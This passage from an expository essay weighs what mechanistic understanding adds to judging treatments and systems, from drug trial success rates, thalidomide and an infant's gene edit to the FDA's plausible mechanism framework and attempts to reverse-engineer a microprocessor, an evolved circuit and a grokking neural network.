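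The antibodies can also cause swelling in the brain. Scans showed it in 12.6% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, compared with about 2% on a placebo. Most people with swelling had no symptoms, but investigators linked three deaths to donanemab. Side effects may also have shown some patients and families which treatment the patient was getting, which could have influenced the scores. The European Medicines Agency advised against approving lecanemab in July 2024. Four months later it recommended the drug for a narrower group, leaving out people with two copies of a gene variant that makes these side effects more likely.

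The results only partly support the theory. Lecanemab removed about 70% of the amyloid in people who had brain scans, yet they presumably kept declining at nearly three-quarters of the usual rate, like the rest of the group. Supporters of the theory answer that by the time symptoms appear, amyloid has already started other damage that continues without it. In their favour, donanemab worked better in people with less tau, a second protein that builds up later in the disease. Their explanation is reasonable, but it resembles the surgeons' claim that they had operated too late. Clearing amyloid in people who have no symptoms yet would be a good test. A trial of solanezumab in 1,169 such people found no benefit after more than four years, but that antibody did not clear existing plaques.

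### Counting failures and discoveries

These examples are failures that became famous, so they cannot show how often such reasoning fails. Drug companies' overall record is a better guide. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, and two partners counted how many drug programmes moved from each stage of testing to the next between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Share that moved on |
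|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety in small groups | 52.0% |
| Phase 2, usually the first real test of benefit in patients | 28.9% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 57.8% |
| Review by the regulator | 90.6% |

Multiplying the four figures gives 7.9%, the chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market. Drugs fail most often when researchers first test whether they help patients, even though every drug that reaches that point has a plausible rationale and has usually done well in animals.

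A drug can fail for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, such as a poor choice of dose or a company's lack of money. Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures*, looked at 174 failures for which companies had given a reason and found that about half were for lack of benefit and a quarter for safety. We also cannot tell from the success rates whether drugs chosen without any theory would do worse. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics succeed more often than average, so the quality of the theory seems to matter.

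*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, including 50 small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way. For 17 of these, researchers had first chosen a target, usually a protein, and looked for a chemical that acted on it. For 28, they had looked for a useful effect in cells or animals, often without knowing what caused it. The other five were versions of natural substances. Starting from a target was the more common method among drugs that worked in the same way as an earlier drug, as one would expect, since the earlier drug had already shown that acting on the target helped patients.

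The count includes only successes. Seventeen drugs from 200 attempts would be a better record than 28 from 1,000, and nobody knows how many attempts there were. The result also depends on how researchers classify a discovery. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann, 2014) extended the period to 2013 and included antibodies and other large molecules. By its count, 78 of 113 new kinds of drug were discovered by starting from a chosen target. Only eight came from what it called phenotypic screening, testing many chemicals for an effect without a target in mind. Most of the rest started from compounds whose effects were already known.

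*Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and attributed only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs to tests against a chosen target. This figure is a poor measure of current methods because it includes drugs from the long period when hardly any targets were known. But Sadri argues that even the drugs in that 9.4% owe some of their benefit to effects on other parts of the body, which researchers unknowingly selected for when they tested the drugs in animals and people.

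Researchers can be wrong about a drug's target even when the drug passes laboratory tests and enters trials in patients. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs undergoing clinical trials*, used gene editing to remove the supposed targets of several experimental drugs from cancer cells. The cells grew normally without these proteins, which the cancers were thought to need, and the drugs killed the cells just as well as before. To find the actual target of one of the drugs, OTS964, the team grew cells that could survive it and looked for mutations they shared. These pointed to a different protein, CDK11. The experiment cannot show how common such mistakes are, because the team did not choose the drugs at random.

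### Why effects on the body are hard to predict

Many biological systems have backups, so removing a part may appear to do nothing, even though the part may be needed in other conditions. Giaever and colleagues (2002) deleted nearly every gene in yeast, one at a time, and found that fewer than a fifth were essential for growth in a rich laboratory broth. But when Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) grew the same kinds of yeast in more than a thousand conditions, 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them.

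Feedback can cancel a drug's effect. Some cancers have a mutation in the gene BRAF that makes cells keep dividing. Vemurafenib blocks the mutant protein and shrinks tumours in about half of patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, who have the mutation. In bowel cancer with the same mutation, it shrinks tumours in only about one patient in twenty. Prahallad and colleagues (2012) traced the difference to a receptor called EGFR. In bowel cancer cells, blocking BRAF also removes a brake on EGFR, which then signals the cells to divide. Melanoma cells have little EGFR. A prediction based only on the mutation and the drug would have been right for melanoma but wrong for bowel cancer.

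Most parts of the body also do more than one job. The Alzheimer's drug semagacestat blocked an enzyme that cuts amyloid-beta from a larger protein. The enzyme also cuts many other proteins, including Notch, which helps control how cells develop. Doody and colleagues (2013) reported that trial patients on the drug had more skin cancers, and that those on the higher dose became less able to manage everyday tasks. Antioxidants may have a similar problem. *The Involvement of the Oxidative Stress Status in Cancer Pathology* describes a mouse study in which vitamin E and another antioxidant made lung tumours grow faster. The antioxidants reduced DNA damage, as expected, but that damage normally activates p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from multiplying. The study did not test beta-carotene, so it offers only a possible explanation for the results in smokers.

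Some apparent defects are one side of a trade-off. Microbes need iron, and the body lowers the amount in the blood during an infection. Lack of iron also causes anaemia, so giving iron to young children in poor areas seems sensible. Sazawal and colleagues (2006) tested iron and folic acid supplements in young children on Pemba, a Tanzanian island where malaria was common. Children who received them were 12% more likely to die or need hospital treatment. In a smaller group whose blood the researchers had tested, those who were short of iron seemed to benefit, which suggests that the harm fell mainly on children who already had enough.

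### The evolutionary optimality challenge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg based a practical test on this difficulty in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Under their "evolutionary optimality challenge", anyone who proposes to improve the human body should first explain why, if the change is beneficial, people have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer.

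The first is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. A drug that improved thinking but made the brain use more energy might have been harmful then but might be harmless now.

Another possibility is that evolution favours something people do not want. It favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not those traits make anyone happier or healthier. Contraception fails by that standard, but many people have good reasons to use it.

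Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the change. It works through small steps, so it can fail to reach an improvement when a step along the way is harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as a possible example. A smaller appendix might be more likely to become blocked and infected, so natural selection could keep it from shrinking even if people would be better off without one.

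The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that this approach overestimates how well evolution has designed the body. The body also has backups and is divided into fairly separate parts, which limits the damage a change can do. Another weakness of the approach is that evolutionary stories are easy to invent, and a story about why a change should be safe is itself first-principles reasoning.

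The challenge gives mixed results in these cases. It would have raised a useful question about iron, since the body actively lowers iron in the blood during an infection. It would have helped less with beta-carotene, because someone could have answered that smoking is too recent for people to have adapted to it. The heart drugs would have passed easily. Most heart attacks come after people have had their children, so natural selection has done little to prepare the heart for recovering from one. That is a good reason to think a drug could improve on nature, but it gave no grounds to expect that flecainide would make the next heart attack more likely to kill.

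## Successes of mechanistic explanation in medicine

Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats without having established that extra beats cause sudden death. Human genetics can sometimes provide this kind of causal evidence before any patient takes a new drug. If people born with a weak version of a gene have fewer heart attacks, a drug that blocks the protein made from that gene will probably prevent heart attacks too, because the weak version acts like a mild dose of the drug taken since birth. Parents pass on gene variants largely by chance, so comparing people with and without the variant is a little like running a randomised trial.

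### Drugs whose targets have genetic support

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this kind of evidence helps. They sorted drug programmes since 2000 into 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a target and a disease, and compared these with 81,939 known links between a gene and a trait. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. This was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. Minikel and colleagues then calculated:

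relative success = success rate with genetic support / success rate without it

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the start of phase 1 to the market. The industry's overall success rate is 7.9%. If 7% of programmes have genetic support, then roughly 18% of those programmes would reach the market, compared with 7% of the others, so most supported programmes would still fail.

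The ratio was above 2 in 11 of 17 areas of medicine, and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. In most areas it was largest in phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug helps patients. Minikel and colleagues suspect that genetics helps less in areas where many drugs only relieve symptoms, since a painkiller can work without acting on the cause of the pain.

The ratio also depends on how sure researchers are that they have the right gene. It rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Much of the other evidence comes from genome-wide surveys, which often point to a stretch of DNA near several genes. The size of a variant's effect made no clear difference, probably because a common variant may change a gene's activity only slightly, while a drug can block the protein almost completely. For example, variants near the gene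 for the enzyme that statins block have only small effects on cholesterol.

One weakness of the study is that most of the genetic evidence emerged after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* criticises similar earlier studies for this, and concludes that nobody yet knows how much companies would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets. But King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that for single-gene diseases, genetic evidence also predicted later successes.

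The ratio also covers only drugs that had reached trials in people, so a company can't use it to estimate how many genes would make good targets. In type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes behind rare inherited forms of the disease. Approved drugs act on only three more of the 862 genes that genome surveys have linked to the disease.

The original comparison depends on a commercial database, but *ct-validation*, a software package released in 2026, lets others rerun it with public data. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, reports that about 60% of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support. This figure means little without the share of failed drugs that also had genetic support.

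Genetic support is a slightly odd example of mechanistic knowledge, because it can show that a protein matters in a disease while leaving most of the steps between them unexplained. Its advantage over the reasoning behind the heart drugs may be that it comes from observing what happens to people when that protein differs.

### Thalidomide

The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, without knowing how it worked. Doctors in dozens of countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was too weak. In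 1962 Congress responded with a law that required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their products work.

The thalidomide disaster was a failure of testing as well as understanding, since nobody had shown that the drug was safe in pregnancy. But the usual animal tests could easily have missed the danger, because thalidomide causes severe birth defects in rabbits and monkeys but seldom in mice or rats.

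Thalidomide had other uses. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and the patient's painful skin inflammation cleared up. In 1999 Singhal and colleagues reported giving it to 84 people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, after other treatments had failed. In 27 of them, the level of a protein used to track the cancer fell by at least a quarter. The doctors tried it because it stops the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need, but this effect now appears to be at most a minor part of how the drug works.

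In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Japan found the protein that thalidomide acts on. They attached the drug to tiny beads, mixed the beads with an extract from human cells, and found that a protein called cereblon stuck to the drug. Then they gave zebrafish and chick embryos a form of cereblon that thalidomide cannot bind to, and the drug did much less damage to the embryos' fins and limbs.

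The protein cereblon helps cells mark unwanted proteins for destruction. Thalidomide changes the shape of cereblon's surface, so that it also marks proteins it normally wouldn't. In 2014, two teams found that lenalidomide, a close relative of thalidomide, makes cells destroy two proteins that myeloma cells need to survive. In 2018, researchers found that thalidomide also makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein involved in forming limbs. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar limb defects. Mice have slightly different versions of cereblon and SALL4, which protect them from these defects. One mechanism therefore explains the effect on the cancer, probably much of the harm to babies, and the misleading results in mice.

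Chemists developed lenalidomide, which reached the market in 2005, and its relative pomalidomide by altering thalidomide and testing the results, before anyone knew that thalidomide acts through cereblon. They later used that knowledge to design the newer myeloma drugs iberdomide and mezigdomide to bind cereblon more tightly.

Chemists have also built molecules with one end that binds cereblon and another that binds a protein they want to remove. Vepdegestrant uses this method to make breast cancer cells destroy their oestrogen receptors. In a trial of 624 patients published in 2025, it held back the disease for a median of 5.0 months in people whose tumours had a mutated receptor gene, compared with 2.1 months on a standard drug. Across all patients, the figures were 3.8 and 3.6 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chemists used their knowledge of cereblon to design a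 drug that worked, but they needed a trial to find out which patients it helped.

### A gene edit for one infant

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a disease that affects about one person in 1.3 million. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. His doctors in Philadelphia could trace the disease from its cause to its symptoms:

1. One DNA letter in a copy of KJ's CPS1 gene was a T instead of a C. This created a stop signal partway through the gene, so his cells could not make the whole enzyme from it. His other copy had a different fault.
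2. The CPS1 enzyme combines ammonia with bicarbonate, an early step in turning ammonia into urea, which leaves the body in urine.
3. Without the enzyme, ammonia from the breakdown of protein built up in his blood.
4. High levels of ammonia damage the brain.

People with one working copy of the gene are generally healthy, so correcting one copy in enough liver cells should help. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed a *base editor*, a protein that changes one DNA letter into another. Tiny particles of fat delivered the instructions for making the editor to the liver, along with a piece of RNA that guided it to the mutation. The editor changed the letter opposite the faulty T, and the cell's normal repair processes then replaced the T with a C.

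The team had about six months to prepare the treatment. They compared possible editors in human cells carrying KJ's mutation and tested the best one in mice with the same mutation. They also checked its safety in monkeys and searched human cells for changes where the guide might attach to the DNA by mistake. The FDA then allowed the treatment for KJ alone.

KJ received his first two infusions at about seven and eight months old. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that in the seven weeks after the first infusion he could eat more protein while taking half as much of the medicine that removes surplus nitrogen. He had no serious side effects and recovered from viral infections, which can trigger dangerous rises in ammonia in children with this disease. He had a third infusion and went home in June 2025.

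KJ's improvement is good evidence that the treatment worked, because eating more protein on less medicine should have made his ammonia problem worse. Still, he had no untreated twin for comparison, and some babies with milder disease cope better as they grow. His improvement is weaker evidence of how well the treatment worked. His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they did not directly measure how many cells the edit had reached. A few weeks of observation also could not show whether the benefit would last or whether an unintended edit might cause cancer years later.

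Knowing the correct cause of a disease isn't always enough to cure it. *Nucleic Acid Therapeutics in Rare Disease* describes milasen, a drug that researchers designed for one girl with Batten disease, which destroys the brain. Her seizures became shorter and less frequent, but she died in 2021, about three years after treatment began. The drug targeted the right mutation but could not restore the brain cells she had already lost.

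### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

A company cannot run a large trial of a treatment made for one mutation if only a handful of people have it. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, used KJ's case to propose a way of approving such treatments. The agency followed with a draft guidance document in February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains its five conditions:

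1. Researchers have identified a specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that fault or on a process closely connected with it.
3. Doctors know how the disease develops without treatment.
4. There is evidence that the treatment edited or otherwise acted on its target.
5. Patients get better, or their disease takes a better course.

Under the fifth condition, a convincing mechanism is not enough for approval. The FDA still requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, the standard Congress adopted after thalidomide. It would normally accept one well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, which could include proof that the drug reached its target. The study may compare patients with their own earlier condition or with records of untreated patients, instead of including an untreated group.

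This comparison works best when the disease has a predictable course. If a share *q* of patients would improve without treatment, the chance that all of *n* patients would improve without it is *q*ⁿ. In a disease where half of patients improve anyway, three out of three would do so 12.5% of the time. If only one patient in 100 improves anyway, the chance that a single treated patient would have improved without treatment is 1%.

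The FDA would also require companies to keep studying patients after approval. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2025) lists what the officials wanted companies to look for, including unintended edits, loss of benefit over time, and effects on children's growth. The original article would have excluded treatments that act on later steps in the disease, but the February draft allows some of them if researchers understand those steps well.

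Critics mostly support the aim but want clearer limits. In comments to the FDA, the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026) objects that the draft does not define terms such as "robust" results, which matters because a few patients can easily improve by chance. It also wants the FDA to state that reaching the target, or having a plausible mechanism, does not by itself confirm a benefit. It notes that many patients with rare diseases already receive some treatment, so records of untreated patients may be missing or out of date.

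The legal scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Steven Joffe worry that the FDA's plausible mechanism framework will spread to diseases in which ordinary trials are possible. Their comment, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), cites FDA leaders who said publicly that they would not limit it to extremely rare diseases. Some patient groups worry instead that the framework will be too narrow. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that they want it to cover treatments that only slow a disease, as well as those with dramatic effects. This is reasonable, but slower decline in three or four patients is very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

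The most difficult problem is deciding what evidence to require for the next mutation. Under the draft, a company with an approved gene editor could add versions for other mutations based on a well-supported mechanism. Craven (2026), in *Former officials propose changes to FDA’s plausible mechanism pathway*, reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, and Maarika Kimbrell, another former official, want the agency to specify what a company must show before it applies results from one version to another. They are right to ask for this because, although experience with the editor and the fat particles is still relevant when only the guide RNA changes, each new guide may attach to different wrong places in the DNA.

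In October 2026 the FDA issued a second draft guidance, which covers only gene editing. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, it would let a company develop several versions of a product under one application to begin trials. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes the plan as a way to approve treatments for different groups of patients with the same disease. Comments on FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) closed on 27 November. Both documents are apparently still drafts, and neither binds the agency.

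### When a mechanism can replace a large trial

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would normally ask for one trial instead of two, even for common diseases, along with other evidence that could include knowledge of the drug's mechanism. The agency might still ask for two trials when the mechanism was vague or when the trial measured only an indirect sign of health.

By Bayes' rule, one positive trial typically raises a treatment's chance of working from 10% to 64%, and a second raises it to 97%. To replace one of these trials, knowledge of the mechanism would have to raise the chance from 10% to 64% before any trial began. If genetic support multiplied the chance by 2.6, the chance would rise only to 26%, and one positive trial would then raise it to 85%. The comparison is rough, because reaching the market is not the same as working, but it suggests that genetic support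 alone is a poor substitute for a second trial.

KJ's doctors had much stronger evidence. A known mutation caused his disease, and the treatment corrected it directly. Only a few steps separated the edit from his symptoms, and doctors already understood each one. Within weeks, they could also track the result through his diet, medicine and blood. Because children with severe CPS1 deficiency seldom improve like this on their own, one patient could provide useful evidence. Waiting for a trial would have been dangerous, and there were too few patients for one.

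Most common diseases lack several of these features. *From Signal to Certainty* argues that drugs for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease common among smokers, should need more than one trial. Researchers don't fully understand how the disease develops, and they lack reliable early signs that a drug is helping. Similarly, a scan can confirm that an Alzheimer's drug removed amyloid, but not that the patient will remember more.

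Even a short, well-understood causal chain is better evidence of benefit than of safety. Researchers can trace the steps from a gene edit to lower ammonia, but a side effect may come through a part of the body they had no reason to examine. Thalidomide's makers could have learned exactly how it calms people and still known nothing about SALL4. The possible harms were worth risking for KJ because his disease was so likely to kill him.

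## Attempts to work out chips, evolved circuits and neural networks

KJ Muldoon's doctors relied on a short chain of causes that biochemists had already worked out. Longer chains are harder to study in a living body, where researchers can safely remove or measure very little. Machines are easier to study because researchers can record every part and repeat a test thousands of times. Some scientists have therefore tested their methods on machines that engineers already understood, so that they could check the answers.

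### A radio and a microprocessor

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, noticed that his field seemed to understand less as it collected more facts. Biologists had published over 23,000 papers on the protein p53, yet its role seemed only more mysterious. He blamed the field's methods in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), and imagined biologists using them on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

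The biologists buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that some radios need a graphite part instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part a radio needs. Both parts are apparently aerials, but none of the biologists knows what an aerial does.

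The biologists' catalogue of parts would help them replace a burnt-out part, but it would not help if several parts were out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks normal and has the usual connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a precise language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. Biologists' diagrams mostly show proteins joined by arrows.

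Some people thought cells were too complex to study this way. Lazebnik replied that a method that works poorly on a radio is unlikely to work better on a cell. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the engineer's method would work on a cell. People built the radio from standard parts, and its diagram showed everything that mattered.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) experimented on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. Their simulation was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviours.

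Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. To add two numbers, the chip sends them to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates. Each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this account.

They first forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Interfering with any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and one game may happen to need that operation at the start when the others don't. A neuroscientist looking only at the results might wrongly conclude that the chip has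 Donkey Kong transistors. The results would also be a poor guide to which transistors a fourth game needs.

Other methods misled in different ways. Some transistors switched more often after the chip displayed a pixel of a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to light. But Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors did not directly control brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections but missed others.

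Jonas and Kording also used a method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This is a real discovery, but they recognised it by comparing the patterns with 25 signals they already knew, which someone studying an unfamiliar chip could not do.

### Better methods and better questions

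The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains change as they learn, have backups for damaged parts, and evolved to be highly specialised, so methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain. Specialisation might make removing a region more informative, but backups make such experiments harder to interpret, as with the yeast genes that seemed unnecessary until biologists changed the growing conditions. Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is smaller, has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

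Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand the chip, but not with these methods alone. Removing transistors would have told them more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran, for example by making it add repeatedly. It would also have helped to know what to look for, since someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can search for them.

Removing several parts at once can reveal backups. If a network scores 100 points with part A, part B or both, and 0 without them, removing only one doesn't change the score, so neither seems to matter. A part's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds when the parts are added in a random order. A adds 100 points if it comes before B and none if it comes after. Each happens half the time, so A's Shapley value is 50, and so is B's.

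Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts of a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders. When they removed one part at a time, taking out unit 0 and its 11 connections made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When they averaged over many combinations of removed parts, unit 0 turned out to be the most important in the network. This ranking is better, but it doesn't show what the unit does. To find that out, they had to look at how unit 0 and another unit inhibit themselves and each other.

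Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502. They disturbed its transistors to find out which affect which, then trained a neural network on the results for half of the chip. The network had to infer the influences in the other half from normal activity alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 for Donkey Kong, against 0.13 for the best standard methods, and it did about as well on the other two games without retraining. But the method needs many known causes and effects to learn from, and these are scarce for a brain. Its output is also only a list of influences, which does not explain how the chip adds.

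Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip, but it did not make their results easier to understand. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that an explanation must be much shorter than a full description of the system, which rules out storing a copy. A student's account of the 6502 meets this requirement, since a few pages about instructions, registers and adders cover thousands of transistors. But such a short account is possible only because the chip's designers worked in those terms.

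### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit without any such plan. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), presented at a conference in 1996, describes an experiment on a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, ideally by giving 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had only 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought the task impossible because each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

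A string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined how the cells were connected and what each one did. Thompson started with 50 random strings and repeated these steps:

1. Load each string onto the real chip and play it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone.
2. Score the string by how much the circuit's average output differs between the two tones.
3. Keep the best string, and make 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, with better ones more likely to be parents.

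The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 rounds the best one mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 it worked perfectly. Thompson stopped after 5,000 rounds. At five seconds a test, testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 rounds takes about two weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. A program held cells at a constant value and left them that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but did not establish which.

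This is a problem for Lazebnik's remedy, because Thompson had a complete circuit diagram in the engineers' own language, and it left out something the circuit needed. Thompson explains that designers can rely on diagrams because they divide a system into parts, limit how the parts may affect each other, and build larger parts in the same way. Evolution instead used any physical effect that raised the circuit's score.

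The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. The chip had stayed within 5°C of about 31°C during the experiment, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. Moving the best circuit to another part of the chip cut its score by about 7%, but another 100 rounds of evolution restored perfect performance.

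As a solution, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, and keeping those that worked on all of them. This could work without anyone having to explain the circuit. He admitted that no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

### Chips designed by algorithms

Algorithms now design some parts for wireless chips. In December 2024, researchers at Princeton published designs that an AI system produced in hours instead of weeks. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the chips were more efficient than existing ones and that a human designer would have been very unlikely to think of them. *End-to-End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* (2025) describes a similar method, which chooses a radio circuit and then the shapes of the metal structures connected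 to it. The results are often "non-traditional and non-intuitive", but engineers have made some of these chips and measured their performance.

These chips are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit. Engineers may not be able to say why a piece of metal has one odd shape rather than another, but they can use the laws of electromagnetism to calculate what a given shape will do. Thompson did not know which physical effects his circuit used.

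Engineers can also limit what they don't understand to small parts with known functions. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-designed photonic circuits beyond human intuition* describes a chip that uses light instead of electric current and contains hundreds of computer-designed components, including mirrors and devices that separate wavelengths. An engineer who knows that a component is a mirror can test it as one and use it in a larger design, even if its pattern of tiny structures looks arbitrary.

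Software engineers also have to decide how much to explain. One who blogs as nelhage used to investigate why individual servers had crashed, but came to think it was usually better to make the whole system survive a crash. In systems that change quickly, detailed knowledge soon goes out of date. He also spent months, on and off, trying to work out why a 200-line program that trained a neural network to play Pong kept failing. The program was feeding in misaligned frames of the game. The network still learned from them for a while, which made the mistake hard to find, and he discovered it mostly by accident. He now changes such programs in small steps and tests after each one.

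### A network that adds on a circle

Some researchers have nevertheless worked out a trained network in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small networks that had learned *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their main example used a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

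There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training it rather suddenly learned to add pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by combining rotations. It does this at five speeds. At speed k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this position by two waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and treats b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

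cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b on the circle. The circle takes care of the clock arithmetic, because going past 112 leads back to 0. To choose an answer, the network compares this position with every candidate c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The left-hand side reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer. With k = 1, however, an answer wrong by one position would score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network avoids this problem by adding the results for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one position would score about −2.

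A description that fits a network's activity could still be wrong about how it works, as the rhythms in the 6502 showed. The team therefore tested its explanation by intervening in the network and measuring the effect on the *loss*, a number that rises as the network's answers get worse.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five key waves from the output | Rises significantly |
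| Remove everything except the key waves from the output | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Block the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of a + b to the output | Rises to 5.27 |

In the last case the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would give a loss of about 4.7. The improvement in the second row suggests that the rest of the output was mostly noise.

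Jonas and Kording also disabled parts and watched what happened, but Nanda and colleagues had a specific explanation that predicted which changes would do harm. They could also remove a wave, which is spread over many neurons, rather than just one neuron at a time.

The explanation also showed what had happened during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 rounds. It then gradually built the method based on waves, up to about round 9,400, but its score on new pairs hardly changed, so test scores alone would not have revealed this progress. The score rose sharply only when the network lost the memorised answers. Even with this explanation, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

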